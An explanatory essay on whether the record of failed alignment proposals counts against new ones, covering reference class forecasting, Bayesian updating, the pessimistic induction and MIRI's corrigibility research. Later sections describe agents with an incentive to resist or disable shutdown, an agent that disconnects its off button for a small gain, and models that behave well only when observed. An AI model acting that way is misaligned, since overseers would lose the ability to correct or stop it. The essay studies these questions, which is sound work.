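# Using the record of past failed attempts as evidence against new proposals for solving alignment

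## The argument from past failures and the ideas it rests on

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. An alignment proposal is a method or research programme meant to achieve all or part of this. Examples include training a system by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and designing an agent that would let its operators switch it off. Researchers have made many proposals over the past two decades, but nobody has yet shown that any of them would work for a system much more capable than its overseers.

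The track-record argument is that the failure of earlier proposals is evidence that a new one will probably fail too. It tends to appeal to people who have seen several promising ideas fail, and it tends to annoy those who have just come up with a new idea.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, made a version of this argument in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The essay lists 43 numbered points on why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, to kill everyone. Point 37 describes a life cycle in which a young scientist or entrepreneur takes on a hard problem optimistically, ignores veterans' warnings, runs into difficulties that nobody had foreseen, and becomes a veteran too. A new field has no veterans to give those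 warnings. Yudkowsky's example is the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, whose proposers thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. They were far too optimistic, but the result was mostly embarrassment. In alignment, Yudkowsky argues, the first major failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it, so newcomers should adopt the veterans' pessimism in advance.

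This advice rests on a sound principle of probability. A person's probability for a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a researcher gives her proposal a 60% chance of working, but expects a year of effort to lower her estimate to 20% almost regardless of what happens, then 60% is the wrong estimate for her to hold now.

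The principle does not settle whether the disappointment is predictable, and several alignment researchers doubt that it is. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) objects that Yudkowsky's picture of how research goes is not grounded in the history of science or in experience of working disciplines. Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team went through the whole list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022). Their only published comment on point 37 was "mostly disagree", and the reason given was that humanity is generally rather risk-averse, as its drug regulators show. That is a fair observation about institutions, but a weaker answer to a claim about how inventors judge their own inventions.

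### The argument step by step

Point 37 is a loose relative of the track-record argument, since Yudkowsky draws on ambitious undertakings in general and never counts alignment proposals. Most of his other points give particular technical reasons for expecting trouble. The argument from the record alone runs like this:

1. People have made many alignment proposals, and none has succeeded.
2. The new proposal resembles the earlier ones in whatever made them fail.
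3. Where a new case resembles a set of old ones, the share of old ones that succeeded is a reasonable first estimate of its chances.
4. So the new proposal starts with a low probability of success.
5. Nothing that a reader could learn from the proposal would raise that probability enough to matter.
6. So one may dismiss it unread.

The weak form of the argument stops at step 4. Someone who accepts it still reads the proposal but holds it to a higher standard. The strong form continues to step 6, which depends on step 5, a separate claim about how much can be learned by reading. People who conclude from "this will probably fail" that "this is not worth a look" have usually assumed step 5 without noticing.

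The earlier steps are also open to question. "None has succeeded" covers both proposals that somebody refuted and proposals that have not failed but could not be tried, because the systems they were meant for did not exist. Step 2 depends on which attempts count as similar, which people disagree about sharply. It also assumes that earlier failures had a cause that a new attempt would share. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown, and he takes this as a sign of how hard it is to achieve this property, which researchers call corrigibility. Christiano considers the failure "not much evidence", because society has spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established fields routinely solve.

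Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to the strong form on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares alignment researchers to the alchemists of 1100, who might have offered six different plans for making gold out of lead. None of the plans was going to work, and alignment, on this view, is at a similarly immature stage. The example persuades because a modern reader knows that no chemical procedure turns one element into another. An observer in 1100 knew only that earlier plans had failed, and could not have told from this whether a seventh was hopeless or merely unlikely to work. The comparison therefore depends on the claim that alignment is immature, which a critic can dispute while accepting that every attempt on the list failed.

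### Judging a case by its class

There is a long literature on step 3, the move from a record to an estimate. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report by two psychologists for the US defence research agency, divides the information available to a forecaster into two kinds. Singular information is about the case being forecast, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. Kahneman and Tversky found that people rely mainly on singular information, even when they have little of it, and give too little weight to distributional information.

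Kahneman and Tversky gave the name "planning fallacy" to the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite experience of earlier overruns. They explained it partly by arithmetic. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather holds and so on. Each setback may be unlikely, but the chance of at least one can still be high. With ten independent setbacks, each with a 10% chance, it is about 65%. Planners who go through the parts one by one tend to miss this. People can make the same error when they judge an alignment proposal that needs many separate assumptions to hold. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that planners stop listing ways the plan might go wrong and ask how long such projects usually take. Forecasters now call this the outside view, and prediction from the details of the case the inside view.

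Kahneman's own experience shows the difference. He belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members each estimated that they would need between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, the expert recalled, and of the rest none had taken less than seven years. The expert also rated the present team slightly below average. They carried on regardless and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the result. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story to introduce a formal procedure, reference class forecasting, which has three steps:

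- choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new one;
- find the distribution of outcomes in that class;
- place the new project in the distribution.

The method was first used in practice on Edinburgh's tram. In 2004 the promoters of Line 2 estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for a committee of the Scottish Parliament, using figures that Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had drawn from completed rail projects. By those figures, a rail promoter had to add 40% to the base cost for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. For Line 2, that meant budgets of £357 million and £400 million. Arup could therefore say that the promoters had less than an even chance of staying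 within their budget, without predicting any specific problem.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the tram's cost overrun at 52% in real terms. This figure covers the whole tram, not just Line 2, so it isn't an exact test of the 2004 forecast, but it lies between the two uplifts that Arup used. The overrun was not an outlier in their class of 63 light rail projects, where only overruns of 143% or more counted as outliers.

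This method is harder to apply to alignment, because somebody has to judge whether an alignment proposal failed, whereas every rail project ends with a bill that can be compared with the budget. Flyvbjerg and Budzier think 20 to 30 similar projects are typically enough to begin with. But Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for new technologies, and that a forecast based on precedent may miss outcomes without any precedent. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that some problems are "essentially unique", such as predicting when somebody would find an effective cure for leukaemia, and alignment looks much like one of these.

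They did suggest a way around this, which is to predict a different quantity. For example, the percentages by which development projects overrun their budgets can be compared across technologies, even though the costs themselves can't usefully be. The same approach might work here. There are no past cases of aligning a system more capable than any person, but there are some that bear on how often a method that worked in a small demonstration still works on the next generation of models.

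The rail forecasters have another rule that is relevant to new proposals. Planners can claim that their project is better than others in its class, and sometimes they are right. But Flyvbjerg and Budzier require objective evidence before adjusting the forecast, because otherwise the optimism that the method was meant to remove returns. In Edinburgh, the planners were relying on a procurement strategy to reduce the risk, but nobody had tested it when the final business case was submitted.

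### Adding evidence to a base rate

A base rate, the share of cases in a class that had a given outcome, is a starting point. Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far to move from it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds. If a proposal has probability *p* of working, the odds that it works are *p* to 1 − *p*. Then:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new evidence is if the proposal works than if it does not.

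As an invented example, suppose that one in twenty comparable proposals has worked, so a new one starts at odds of 1 to 19. It then passes a laboratory test that 80% of working proposals and 20% of failing ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Passing a second test of the same quality that looks for a different weakness raises the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46%. If only one in two hundred comparable proposals had worked, the probability after the first test would be only 2%. This illustrates the weak form of the track-record argument, in which a bad record means that a new proposal needs more evidence to be believed, but enough evidence can still make it credible.

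Evidence favors a new proposal only if it is more common among proposals that work than among those that fail. If Yudkowsky's life cycle is roughly right, an author's enthusiasm doesn't meet this condition, because failed proposals have enthusiastic authors too. Enthusiasm therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether the proposal will work.

The strong form of the argument holds that nothing a reader could find in a proposal helps predict whether it will succeed. Kahneman and Tversky described a similar case in publishing. If the manuscripts a publisher likes sell no better than those he dislikes, his best sales forecast for any book is the average for its category, and reading the manuscript doesn't improve it. If his impressions predicted sales perfectly, he could ignore the average. Usually the forecast should fall between the average and his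 impression, and closer to the average the less accurate his impressions have been. Someone who dismisses alignment proposals unread, on grounds of probability alone, is assuming that experts' impressions of them don't predict success at all. That may be true of some experts, but it needs to be shown from their past judgements. A busy person can still skip a proposal because the odds are low and reading takes hours, but that decision doesn't change the proposal's chances.

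A record of past attempts does not by itself supply a prior, the probability one holds before considering the current evidence. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that base-rate data are distributional because of their content, whereas a prior is whatever one believed before the latest information came in. The difference matters when a class contains no successes. If its success rate of zero is used as the prior in Bayes' rule, the starting odds are zero, and they remain zero however large the likelihood ratio is.

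### One try or many

The main reply to the track-record argument is that engineers usually succeed by failing first. If researchers can attempt alignment many times and learn from each attempt, a long list of failures may be part of normal progress. Yudkowsky argues that this pattern won't hold to the end, because at some point people will for the first time run an AI capable enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned, and that "first critical try" has to go right. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) ties the idea to the first moment, if there is one, at which AI systems hold a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning overwhelming power.

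Christiano accepts that the critical try must go right, but he rejects the further idea that nothing before it can teach us how, because researchers can already build toy models of alignment failure and run experiments on them. He worries that companies will be able to sell valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to heed what the experiments show. The DeepMind researchers took a similar view. All the comments they published on the critical-try point were "mostly agree", and two people added that the point was misleading, for Christiano's reason. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that he expects to see problems coming and that researchers can work on the underlying ones now. He acknowledged some risk at the point where AI systems become able to take over.

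So the disagreement is about how well lessons from survivable failures carry over to a case that nobody can repeat. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) gives the example of the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had learned a great deal from earlier missions, but not enough to prevent the loss. The example can also support the other side, though, because the engineers survived the failure and could study it.

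A more recent answer to Yudkowsky is that the leap need never be large. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that methods only have to carry over from each model to the next, so those used on GPT-3 need not work on GPT-5.4. A commenter replied that gradual progress does not help if the system at some stage sees that its own aims differ and has the means to act on them. A comment under *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the more general objection that a method must still generalise from failures one can observe to a failure that "kills the observer", however smooth the path between them. Small steps make each generalisation easier to check, but they cannot provide a check on the last one.

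The two positions lead to very different uses of the same record. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working. With thirty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 79%. Learning from the failures would raise that chance, and a cause of failure common to all the attempts would lower it. If only one attempt counts, the chance is 5%. How much people learn from failures depends on the feedback they get. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that forecasters improve when they often face closely similar problems and the outcomes are quick and unequivocal, as they are for meteorologists. Alignment experiments on present models are frequent and quick, but they give much less clear evidence of how a method will behave on a far more capable system.

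Yudkowsky's view also implies that failures deserve more weight than successes. Weak systems are the easier test, so failing on them counts heavily against a method, while succeeding on them leaves open whether it will work on stronger ones. The low starting probability therefore still counts to some extent against even a proposal with an excellent history. Someone who thinks failure is survivable can simply try a proposal with a 5% chance of working, but someone who thinks the next failure may leave no chance to try again would treat the same 5% as a reason not to build the system.

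## Which earlier attempts count as similar

A figure such as 5% depends on which class of past cases someone chooses. Suppose a laboratory proposes a monitor that reads an AI model's internal activity and raises an alarm when the model is deceiving its users. The monitor is an alignment proposal, and alignment proposals from the past two decades have a poor record. It is also a machine-learning method that worked on small models and that its inventors expect to work on large ones, and many such methods have gone on to do so. It is a detector whose target may try to evade it, like a spam filter, and spam filters work fairly well but need constant repair. It is also a safety device fitted to an existing machine, like the pressure gauge on a boiler, and engineers have a good record with those. The monitor's starting probability of success could be close to zero or better than even, depending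 on the class.

Deciding which cases count as similar is what philosophers call the reference class problem. An insurer faces it when a fifty-year-old man both smokes and runs marathons, because smokers tend to die early and marathon runners tend not to. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That helps if the insurer has figures for smokers who run marathons. If she has figures only for each group separately, she can't use the advice to choose between them, and if she keeps adding details to narrow the class, it ends up containing only the man himself. With alignment proposals, two or three details are enough to narrow the class to a single proposal.

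Many philosophers had treated the reference class problem as a defect of one theory, on which a probability is the share of cases in a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival theories have the same trouble whenever they give any real guidance, including versions of the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. Part of his remedy is to treat every probability as conditional on something. The question "How likely is this monitor to work?" is then incomplete. It can have one answer given that the monitor is an alignment proposal and another given that it is a safety device, without contradiction. But anyone deciding whether to fund the monitor still needs to know which answer to act on, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains.

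*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small across many predictions, even though they can't solve it for an individual. An insurer, for example, can be wrong about one customer and still be right on average. Alignment has too few past proposals with clear outcomes for this to work, and the question is usually about a single proposal.

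### Counts and analogies

With so much freedom in choosing a reference class, people can easily present a loose comparison as if it were a statistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, complains in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that this happens constantly in discussions of AI. He had once urged people to take the outside view more often, but then noticed that he and others were using the phrase for many different things. Some meant a reference class with a data set. Others were extrapolating a trend, deferring to a survey of experts, or remarking that an idea sounded like science fiction. Some had noticed a bias in their community and adjusted their estimate to correct for it, choosing the amount by intuition. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class at all.

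Kokotajlo thinks each of these methods can be appropriate, but he objects to calling them all the "outside view". Psychologists and forecasters have tested reference class forecasting, and the other methods get credibility from sharing its label. He therefore recommends that people permanently stop using "outside view" and "inside view" and name the specific method they are using. On his list of replacement terms, an analogy is "like a reference class but with lower standards", meaning that there may be only one or two cases and they may not be very similar.

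A reviewer commenting below the essay agreed that people misuse the term but rejected the ban, pointing out that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", which still refer to something real. The reviewer also thought the slogan had made conversations worse, and would have preferred advice to stop and consider what you mean and to ask others what they mean. Kokotajlo called this milder version very sensible but stood by his own, and said their real disagreement was about how the ban works in practice. Another reader kept using both terms to distinguish arguments from patterns from arguments about mechanisms, without assuming that the first kind is scientifically supported.

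The milder advice is enough for the track-record argument. When somebody says that alignment proposals fail "on the outside view", it is fair to ask for a list of the proposals and their outcomes, so that others can check it. Without a list, the speaker may still be right, but is offering an impression of the field rather than a count.

### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be, running from trivial through steam engine, Apollo, and P versus NP to impossible. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it has been open since 1971. In 2026 a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, tried to put numbers on the scale by comparing person-years of work. AI models, mostly versions of Claude and ChatGPT, produced nearly all the estimates.

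They put alignment work since 2001 at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of about 10,000. Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and the rocketry that led to the Moon landings took 3.3 to 3.7 million. Mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 on P versus NP so far. The author made an admittedly arbitrary guess at how much of the problem remains, which gave a total of 6,000 to 60,000. Dividing the work done on alignment by each total gives the following shares.

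| If alignment is as large a job as | Total person-years | Share done, if 3,600 so far | If 10,000 | If 27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam-engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | 12–24% | 33–67% | 90–180% |
| Rocketry up to Apollo | 3.3–3.7 million | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7–0.8% |
| P versus NP | 6,000–60,000 | 6–60% | 17–167% | 45–450% |

The steam-engine comparison puts alignment now somewhere between 1870, when the outline of a solution was visible, and about 1900, when it was more or less finished. The Apollo comparison puts it between 1945 and 1954, when rockets flew about 200 miles and crashed or blew up, with more than 99% of the work still to come. The author thought the first comparison was a stretch and the second a little too gloomy, and guessed that alignment was 10% to 20% done.

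The choice also changes how one should judge a new proposal. Engineers made boilers safe by accumulating precautions such as safety valves, better materials and inspections. If alignment is like that, abandoned proposals are a normal part of reasonably good progress, and a new one can be useful without solving the whole problem. If alignment is like rocketry in 1950, the early failures show little about what a vastly larger effort would achieve. If it is like P versus NP, most past work may have brought nobody closer to a solution, and another proposal of a familiar type is very unlikely to succeed.

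None of these comparisons is a reference class in Kokotajlo's sense, because each consists of a single case. They are analogies, and their numbers are uncertain. One of ChatGPT's estimates of alignment work was 12,000 to 26,000 person-years and one of Claude's was 5,300 to 8,700. These ranges don't overlap, and the author could not find a clear reason for the difference. The choice of whose work to count matters even more. The steam-engine total includes only people who worked mainly on safety, but the rocketry total includes everybody who worked on rockets. Boiler inspectors, who mostly applied existing safety rules, account for 10,000 to 20,000 person-years, about two thirds of the steam-engine total. Without them the total falls to between 5,000 and 10,000, and even the lowest estimate for alignment would be 36% to 72% of that.

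Steam-engine safety and Apollo are also subject to a selection effect, since we know how much work they took because people finished them. A class of hard technical problems chosen without regard to outcome would include some that nobody solved, and we can't calculate what fraction of the work was done on those because we don't know the total.

P versus NP shows that person-years may be the wrong thing to compare. In person-years it is about as large as boiler safety, yet Olah's scale puts it two marks higher. A government could hire 400,000 people to build a Moon rocket, but there is little reason to think that hiring as many would have settled P versus NP, because the difficulty is that nobody has had the right idea. Mathematicians have partly explained why past ideas failed by finding three barriers (relativization, natural proofs and algebrization), each of which rules out a whole family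 of techniques, in one case on an assumption from cryptography that most experts accept. Someone who receives a new attempt at a proof can therefore check whether it relies only on techniques that one of the barriers covers, instead of counting the old attempts.

### The argument from discarded scientific theories

Philosophers of science have debated an argument with the same structure for decades. Scientific realists hold that our successful theories are at least approximately true. Their opponents reply that most successful past theories turned out to be false, so today's are probably false too. This argument is called the pessimistic induction, and Larry Laudan gave its best-known version in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces his list of once-successful theories, which includes the crystalline spheres that carried the planets,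 the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, and the ether through which light was supposed to travel. Laudan estimated that for every successful past theory we still think was about something real, one could find half a dozen that we don't.

The six-to-one ratio does not come from a survey. Laudan picked his examples because they had been successful and were false, and it isn't obvious how to count theories. Moti Mizrahi tried a random sample. He collected 124 instances of the word "theory" from various sources and picked 40 of them at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about 72% were theories that scientists still accept, and only 15% were theories they had abandoned. A critic can object that this also proves little, since the question is whether the accepted theories will last. But the two results show how much the ratio depends on how the examples are chosen.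 Someone who remembers alignment proposals because of their spectacular flaws will compile a list skewed toward failures, as Laudan's was.

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that even if the ratio is right, it doesn't show that success is a poor sign of truth. Suppose 20 of 1,000 theories are true, and all the true ones succeed, along with 5% of the false ones. Then 20 true theories and 49 false ones succeed. Because true theories are so rare, about 71% of the successful theories are false, even though 95% of false theories fail.

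The same could hold for laboratory tests of alignment methods. If most of the methods that passed such tests later failed, the tests might be worthless, or they might be good tests in a field where very few methods work. A new method's pass is evidence that it works only in the second case, and even then it isn't enough by itself. The list of failures alone can't show which case is true. One would also need to know how many ineffective methods the tests rejected.

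Saatsi (2005), in *Pessimistic induction and two fallacies*, disputes Lewis's diagnosis. He argues that the induction commits no fallacy when we keep its basic objective in mind, and that realists have to attack its premises instead. Laudan's target was the claim that truth best explains a theory's success, and a number of well-chosen counterexamples may be enough to challenge that claim.

To draw conclusions about present theories from past failures, however, the pessimist must also assume that the share of true theories has stayed about the same. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, compare the history of science to an urn. If you pour half the balls into a second urn and draw only from that one, even a fair sample is evidence about the first urn only if both contain the same mixture. Similarly, all the known failures come from the past, and the two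 sides disagree about whether the share of true theories has changed since then.

The growth of science is one reason to think that the mixture has changed. In *How the growth of science ends theory change*, Fahrbach (2009) estimates that scientists have done at least 80% of all scientific work since 1950 and at least 95% since 1915. They had abandoned every theory on Laudan's list by 1915, so all his cases come from the first 5% of the work. Fahrbach also notes that theories of light changed at least four times between 1600 and 1915, while scientists in all fields published about three million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. If that rate still held, we should expect a comparable revolution every other month, because scientists now publish more than six million articles a year. We don't see this. Our best theories, such as evolution and the periodic table, have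 hardly changed in the past 50 to 80 years.

Alignment has grown quickly too, so the failures of its first fifteen years come from a small part of the work so far. That supports Christiano's view that MIRI's early failures are weak evidence. But Fahrbach's argument works because modern theories have survived an enormous number of tests that could have refuted them. Recent alignment methods have been tested in many more experiments than the early ones were, but only on systems that people can still oversee. Brad Wray also objects to Fahrbach that scientists in 1890 or 1950 could have pointed to the recent growth of their own disciplines, and theories they trusted were still rejected later. A similar objection could be made to researchers who say that alignment has only now become a serious field.

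Failures may even be encouraging. In *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, Ruhmkorff gives the example of the detective Hercule Poirot, who clears his first five suspects. Each remaining suspect becomes more likely to be guilty, and Poirot doesn't conclude that nobody committed the murder. Scientific theories of the same phenomenon are also rivals, since at most one can be true, so ruling out false ones makes the rest more likely. But this reasoning depends on the murderer being among the suspects. Ruhmkorff considers a case where that is in doubt, using an urn that starts with 99 white balls and one red ball, which stands for the true theory and has a 10% chance of having leaked out. The chance that the red ball is gone rises to 18% after 50 white balls in a row, 53% after 90, and 92% after 99.

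In this example, people can become more pessimistic about the whole search while growing more hopeful about the next attempt. The first ball has a 0.9% chance of being red. After 90 white balls, the next one has a chance of nearly 5%, even though the urn probably contains no red ball by then. Ruhmkorff doubts that science works like the urn, because scientists don't begin with a complete list of candidates. Alignment researchers don't either, and their proposals aren't strict rivals, since two methods could both work. So ruling out one proposal raises the others' chances less than clearing one suspect raises the chance that another is guilty. Still, the same failures can support "the field is in trouble" more strongly than "this proposal is unlikely to work".

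The philosopher Kyle Stanford has proposed a different induction, based on the record of scientists instead of theories. Scientists often argue by elimination, ruling out every explanation but one and accepting the one that is left. This works only if the right explanation was on their list. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their successors later accepted, and that present scientists probably have the same limitation. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends a restricted version that counts only against conclusions scientists reached by elimination without good reason to think their list was complete.

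This restricted version applies to alignment more directly than Laudan's. Developers often argue for a system's safety by elimination. They list the ways it could go wrong, show that their method blocks each one, and conclude that the system is safe. If earlier researchers regularly missed the way their method would fail, that is a reason to doubt the new list, even if the new method has nothing in common with the old ones. It is not a reason to doubt a modest claim based on direct measurement, such as that a certain kind of training makes a model flatter its users less. Ruhmkorff objects that Stanford's history shows at most that individual scientists are bad at noticing alternatives, not that alternatives exist in any given case. For a developer, that would be a reason to have other people look for failures the inventors missed.

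### Sharing a cause of failure

In each of these disputes, past failures are relevant only if a cause of them is still present. For Lewis's imaginary theories, that cause is the rarity of true ones, and for Stanford's scientists, it is the limits of their imagination. This suggests that a past failure bears on a new proposal to the extent that the two share a cause of failure, and that checking for shared causes is more useful than looking for the right class. If a bridge fell because of bad steel, inspectors should worry about every other bridge made from that steel, whatever its design, but the failure gives them no reason to worry about a wooden bridge of the same shape.

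Magnus and Callender make a related distinction between wholesale arguments, about all or most scientific theories, and retail arguments, about particular ones. They think wholesale arguments are fruitless because nobody can find out what share of all theories is true. In retail arguments, people can usually get the evidence they need. Max Planck opposed the theory that matter consists of atoms, but arguments and experiments later changed his mind. Nobody tried to persuade him with the success rate of theories about atoms. Retail arguments can use statistics, but researchers then have a way to check them. Physicists looking for the W particle had to know how often other events would produce the same traces in their detector, and they could work this out from theories they had already tested separately.

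The claim that alignment proposals fail is a wholesale one. A claim closer to retail is that methods relying on people to judge answers will fail when people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Researchers can investigate this by asking whether earlier methods failed for this reason, whether a new method also depends on human judgement at that point, and whether anything in the new method helps the judges.

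The test also clarifies the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano over MIRI's failure to design an agent that would allow itself to be shut down. If MIRI failed because only a handful of people worked on the problem for a short time, the failure is little evidence about whether a larger team with another approach would succeed. If it failed because almost any agent that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, the failure counts against every proposal that involves such an agent, whoever makes it. Yudkowsky and Christiano would need to look at why the attempts failed, since counting failures can't settle the matter.

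Diagnoses have their own weakness, because people usually make them after the failure. Some realists answer the pessimistic induction by saying that the parts of old theories that produced their successes have survived in modern ones. Kyle Stanford objects that we use modern theories to decide both which parts were true and which parts produced the successes, so the two are bound to match. Someone with a new alignment proposal is similarly tempted to look back at a dozen failures and conclude that they all lacked what their own proposal supplies.

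Still, an honest diagnosis is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly over time. Newton's theory accounted for only 531 arcseconds of the shift per century, and astronomers knew it fell short before Einstein had an alternative. His theory then had to keep what Newton's got right and explain the rest. The diagnosis of an earlier alignment failure is likewise more credible if somebody wrote it down before the new proposal existed or if it comes from people who have nothing to gain from it.

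The number of different causes matters as much as the number of failures. If ten proposals failed for the same reason and a new proposal removes that cause, the ten failures are only weak evidence against it. If they failed for ten different reasons, removing one leaves the other nine, and probably others that nobody has found yet. A proposal that answers the most famous objection may therefore have made less progress than it seems. When nobody knows why the earlier proposals failed, the new one can only be compared with the broad class of attempts. The record of that class should still count as some evidence against it, because an unknown obstacle may remain.

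Steam engines are one of the three comparisons on Olah's scale. Boilers exploded when the pressure got too high, and engineers could measure pressure. A boiler also doesn't behave differently when an inspector is present. The history of steam engines is therefore encouraging if alignment failures come from flaws that tests can reveal. If they come from systems that behave well only while people are watching, we can learn little from it, even if the two problems take a similar number of person-years to solve.

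### Symbolic AI and expert systems

Symbolic AI, the largest abandoned programme in the history of AI, is a good case on which to try the test. From the 1950s to the 1980s, most AI researchers worked on this approach, writing programs that reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. Its main commercial product was the expert system, which stored a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend antibiotics. Companies later lost interest in expert systems, and programs that learn from data took their place. Whether a pessimist can rightly add symbolic AI to the record as a well-funded failure by confident researchers depends on why it failed.

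One obstacle was getting the knowledge into the machine. Specialists often couldn't explain how they reached their judgements, so writing the rules took a long time, and large collections of rules were hard to keep consistent. This made it difficult to build a capable system, but had nothing to do with whether the system would pursue what its users intended. Developers eventually avoided this obstacle by letting programs find the patterns themselves. It is therefore hardly evidence against a proposal to monitor or retrain a modern neural network, such as the deception monitor above.

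It is evidence against some other alignment proposals, though. A plan that relies on a complete written list of forbidden actions, or on a formula for everything that humans value, requires people to do what the specialists couldn't. Training a model on people's ratings avoids this obstacle, because people can often recognise a good answer without being able to define one, although ratings have other problems. Giving a language model a short set of written principles partly avoids it. The principles needn't be complete, because the model has already learned a great deal about what people mean by the words in them, but the developers then depend on the model to fill the gaps as they would have done.

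The other standard explanation for the decline is that expert systems were brittle. They did well on the cases their designers had in mind and gave absurd answers to cases just outside them. This resemblance to alignment seems stronger, since a central worry is that a model that behaves well in training will behave badly in new situations. But the mechanisms are different. An expert system failed because none of its rules fitted the case, and its designers could fix that fault by adding one. A trained network may fail because its training examples fitted several different goals equally well and it learned the wrong one. Adding a rule doesn't correct the learned goal, and the repairs that worked on expert systems don't show how to correct it.

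One could say that both failed "in conditions that nobody had tested", and then they would share a cause. But that description also fits most failures of bridges, drugs and aeroplanes, all of which engineers have learned to make fairly reliable. The reference class problem can therefore return, because people can describe a cause as broadly or as narrowly as they describe a class. A reasonable safeguard is to describe the cause precisely enough to say what would remove it. "The researchers had to write every rule by hand" is precise enough, because learning from data removes that cause. "The researchers were overconfident" is too vague, unless somebody can explain how their confidence made the programs fail.

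An obstacle to capability can also become an obstacle to alignment if a proposal depends on building AI in a particular way. For example, someone might propose building advanced AI entirely out of readable rules, because people can inspect them and see why a program reached its conclusion. The whole record of symbolic AI is then relevant, including the parts that have nothing to do with safety. Anyone proposing this would have to explain how to write or discover enough rules to compete with systems that learn, since otherwise developers would keep using those systems and the safer design would protect nobody.

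## What became of earlier alignment proposals

People who say that alignment proposals keep failing usually mean ideas more recent than symbolic AI. Six come up especially often: MIRI's search for an agent that accepts being shut down, iterated amplification, debate, eliciting latent knowledge, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sparse autoencoders. Like Laudan's discarded theories, these six are not a random sample, but they are better documented than most.

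This section sorts earlier alignment proposals into four categories, because pass and fail are too crude when most of the proposals were meant for systems far more capable than their overseers. A proposal is refuted if somebody showed that it doesn't work, and stalled if its supporters dropped it before anyone settled whether it does. It is absorbed if it partly succeeded and developers made it part of ordinary practice, and untested if nobody has tried it under the conditions it was meant for.

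### An agent that lets people switch it off

*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, described the agent that MIRI was looking for. The agent should shut down when its operators press a button, neither stop them from pressing it nor cause them to, and build the same obedience into any agents it creates. Otherwise it should do its ordinary task.

The leading idea, utility indifference, was to compensate the agent for what it loses by shutting down. Suppose it expects to produce 100 units of value if it keeps running and 10 if it stops. If it expects somebody to press the shutdown button, disabling the button is worth 90 units to it. The designers can add 90 to the value of stopping, so that the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. But the agent then has no reason to keep the button working. If rewiring its factory would raise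 output to 101 units and also disconnect the button, it will do so. It also has no reason to give a button to the agents it builds. Soares and his colleagues pointed out problems of this kind themselves and left the question open.

MIRI's later work is harder to assess. In 2017 it began a new set of research directions, separate from its work on the shutdown problem, and in 2018 it decided to keep most of its results private by default. At the end of 2020 it announced that the new directions had largely failed, in the sense that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and made policy and public communication its priority. MIRI has published so little of the work it began in 2017 that outsiders can't check whether a new proposal shares the cause of its failure.

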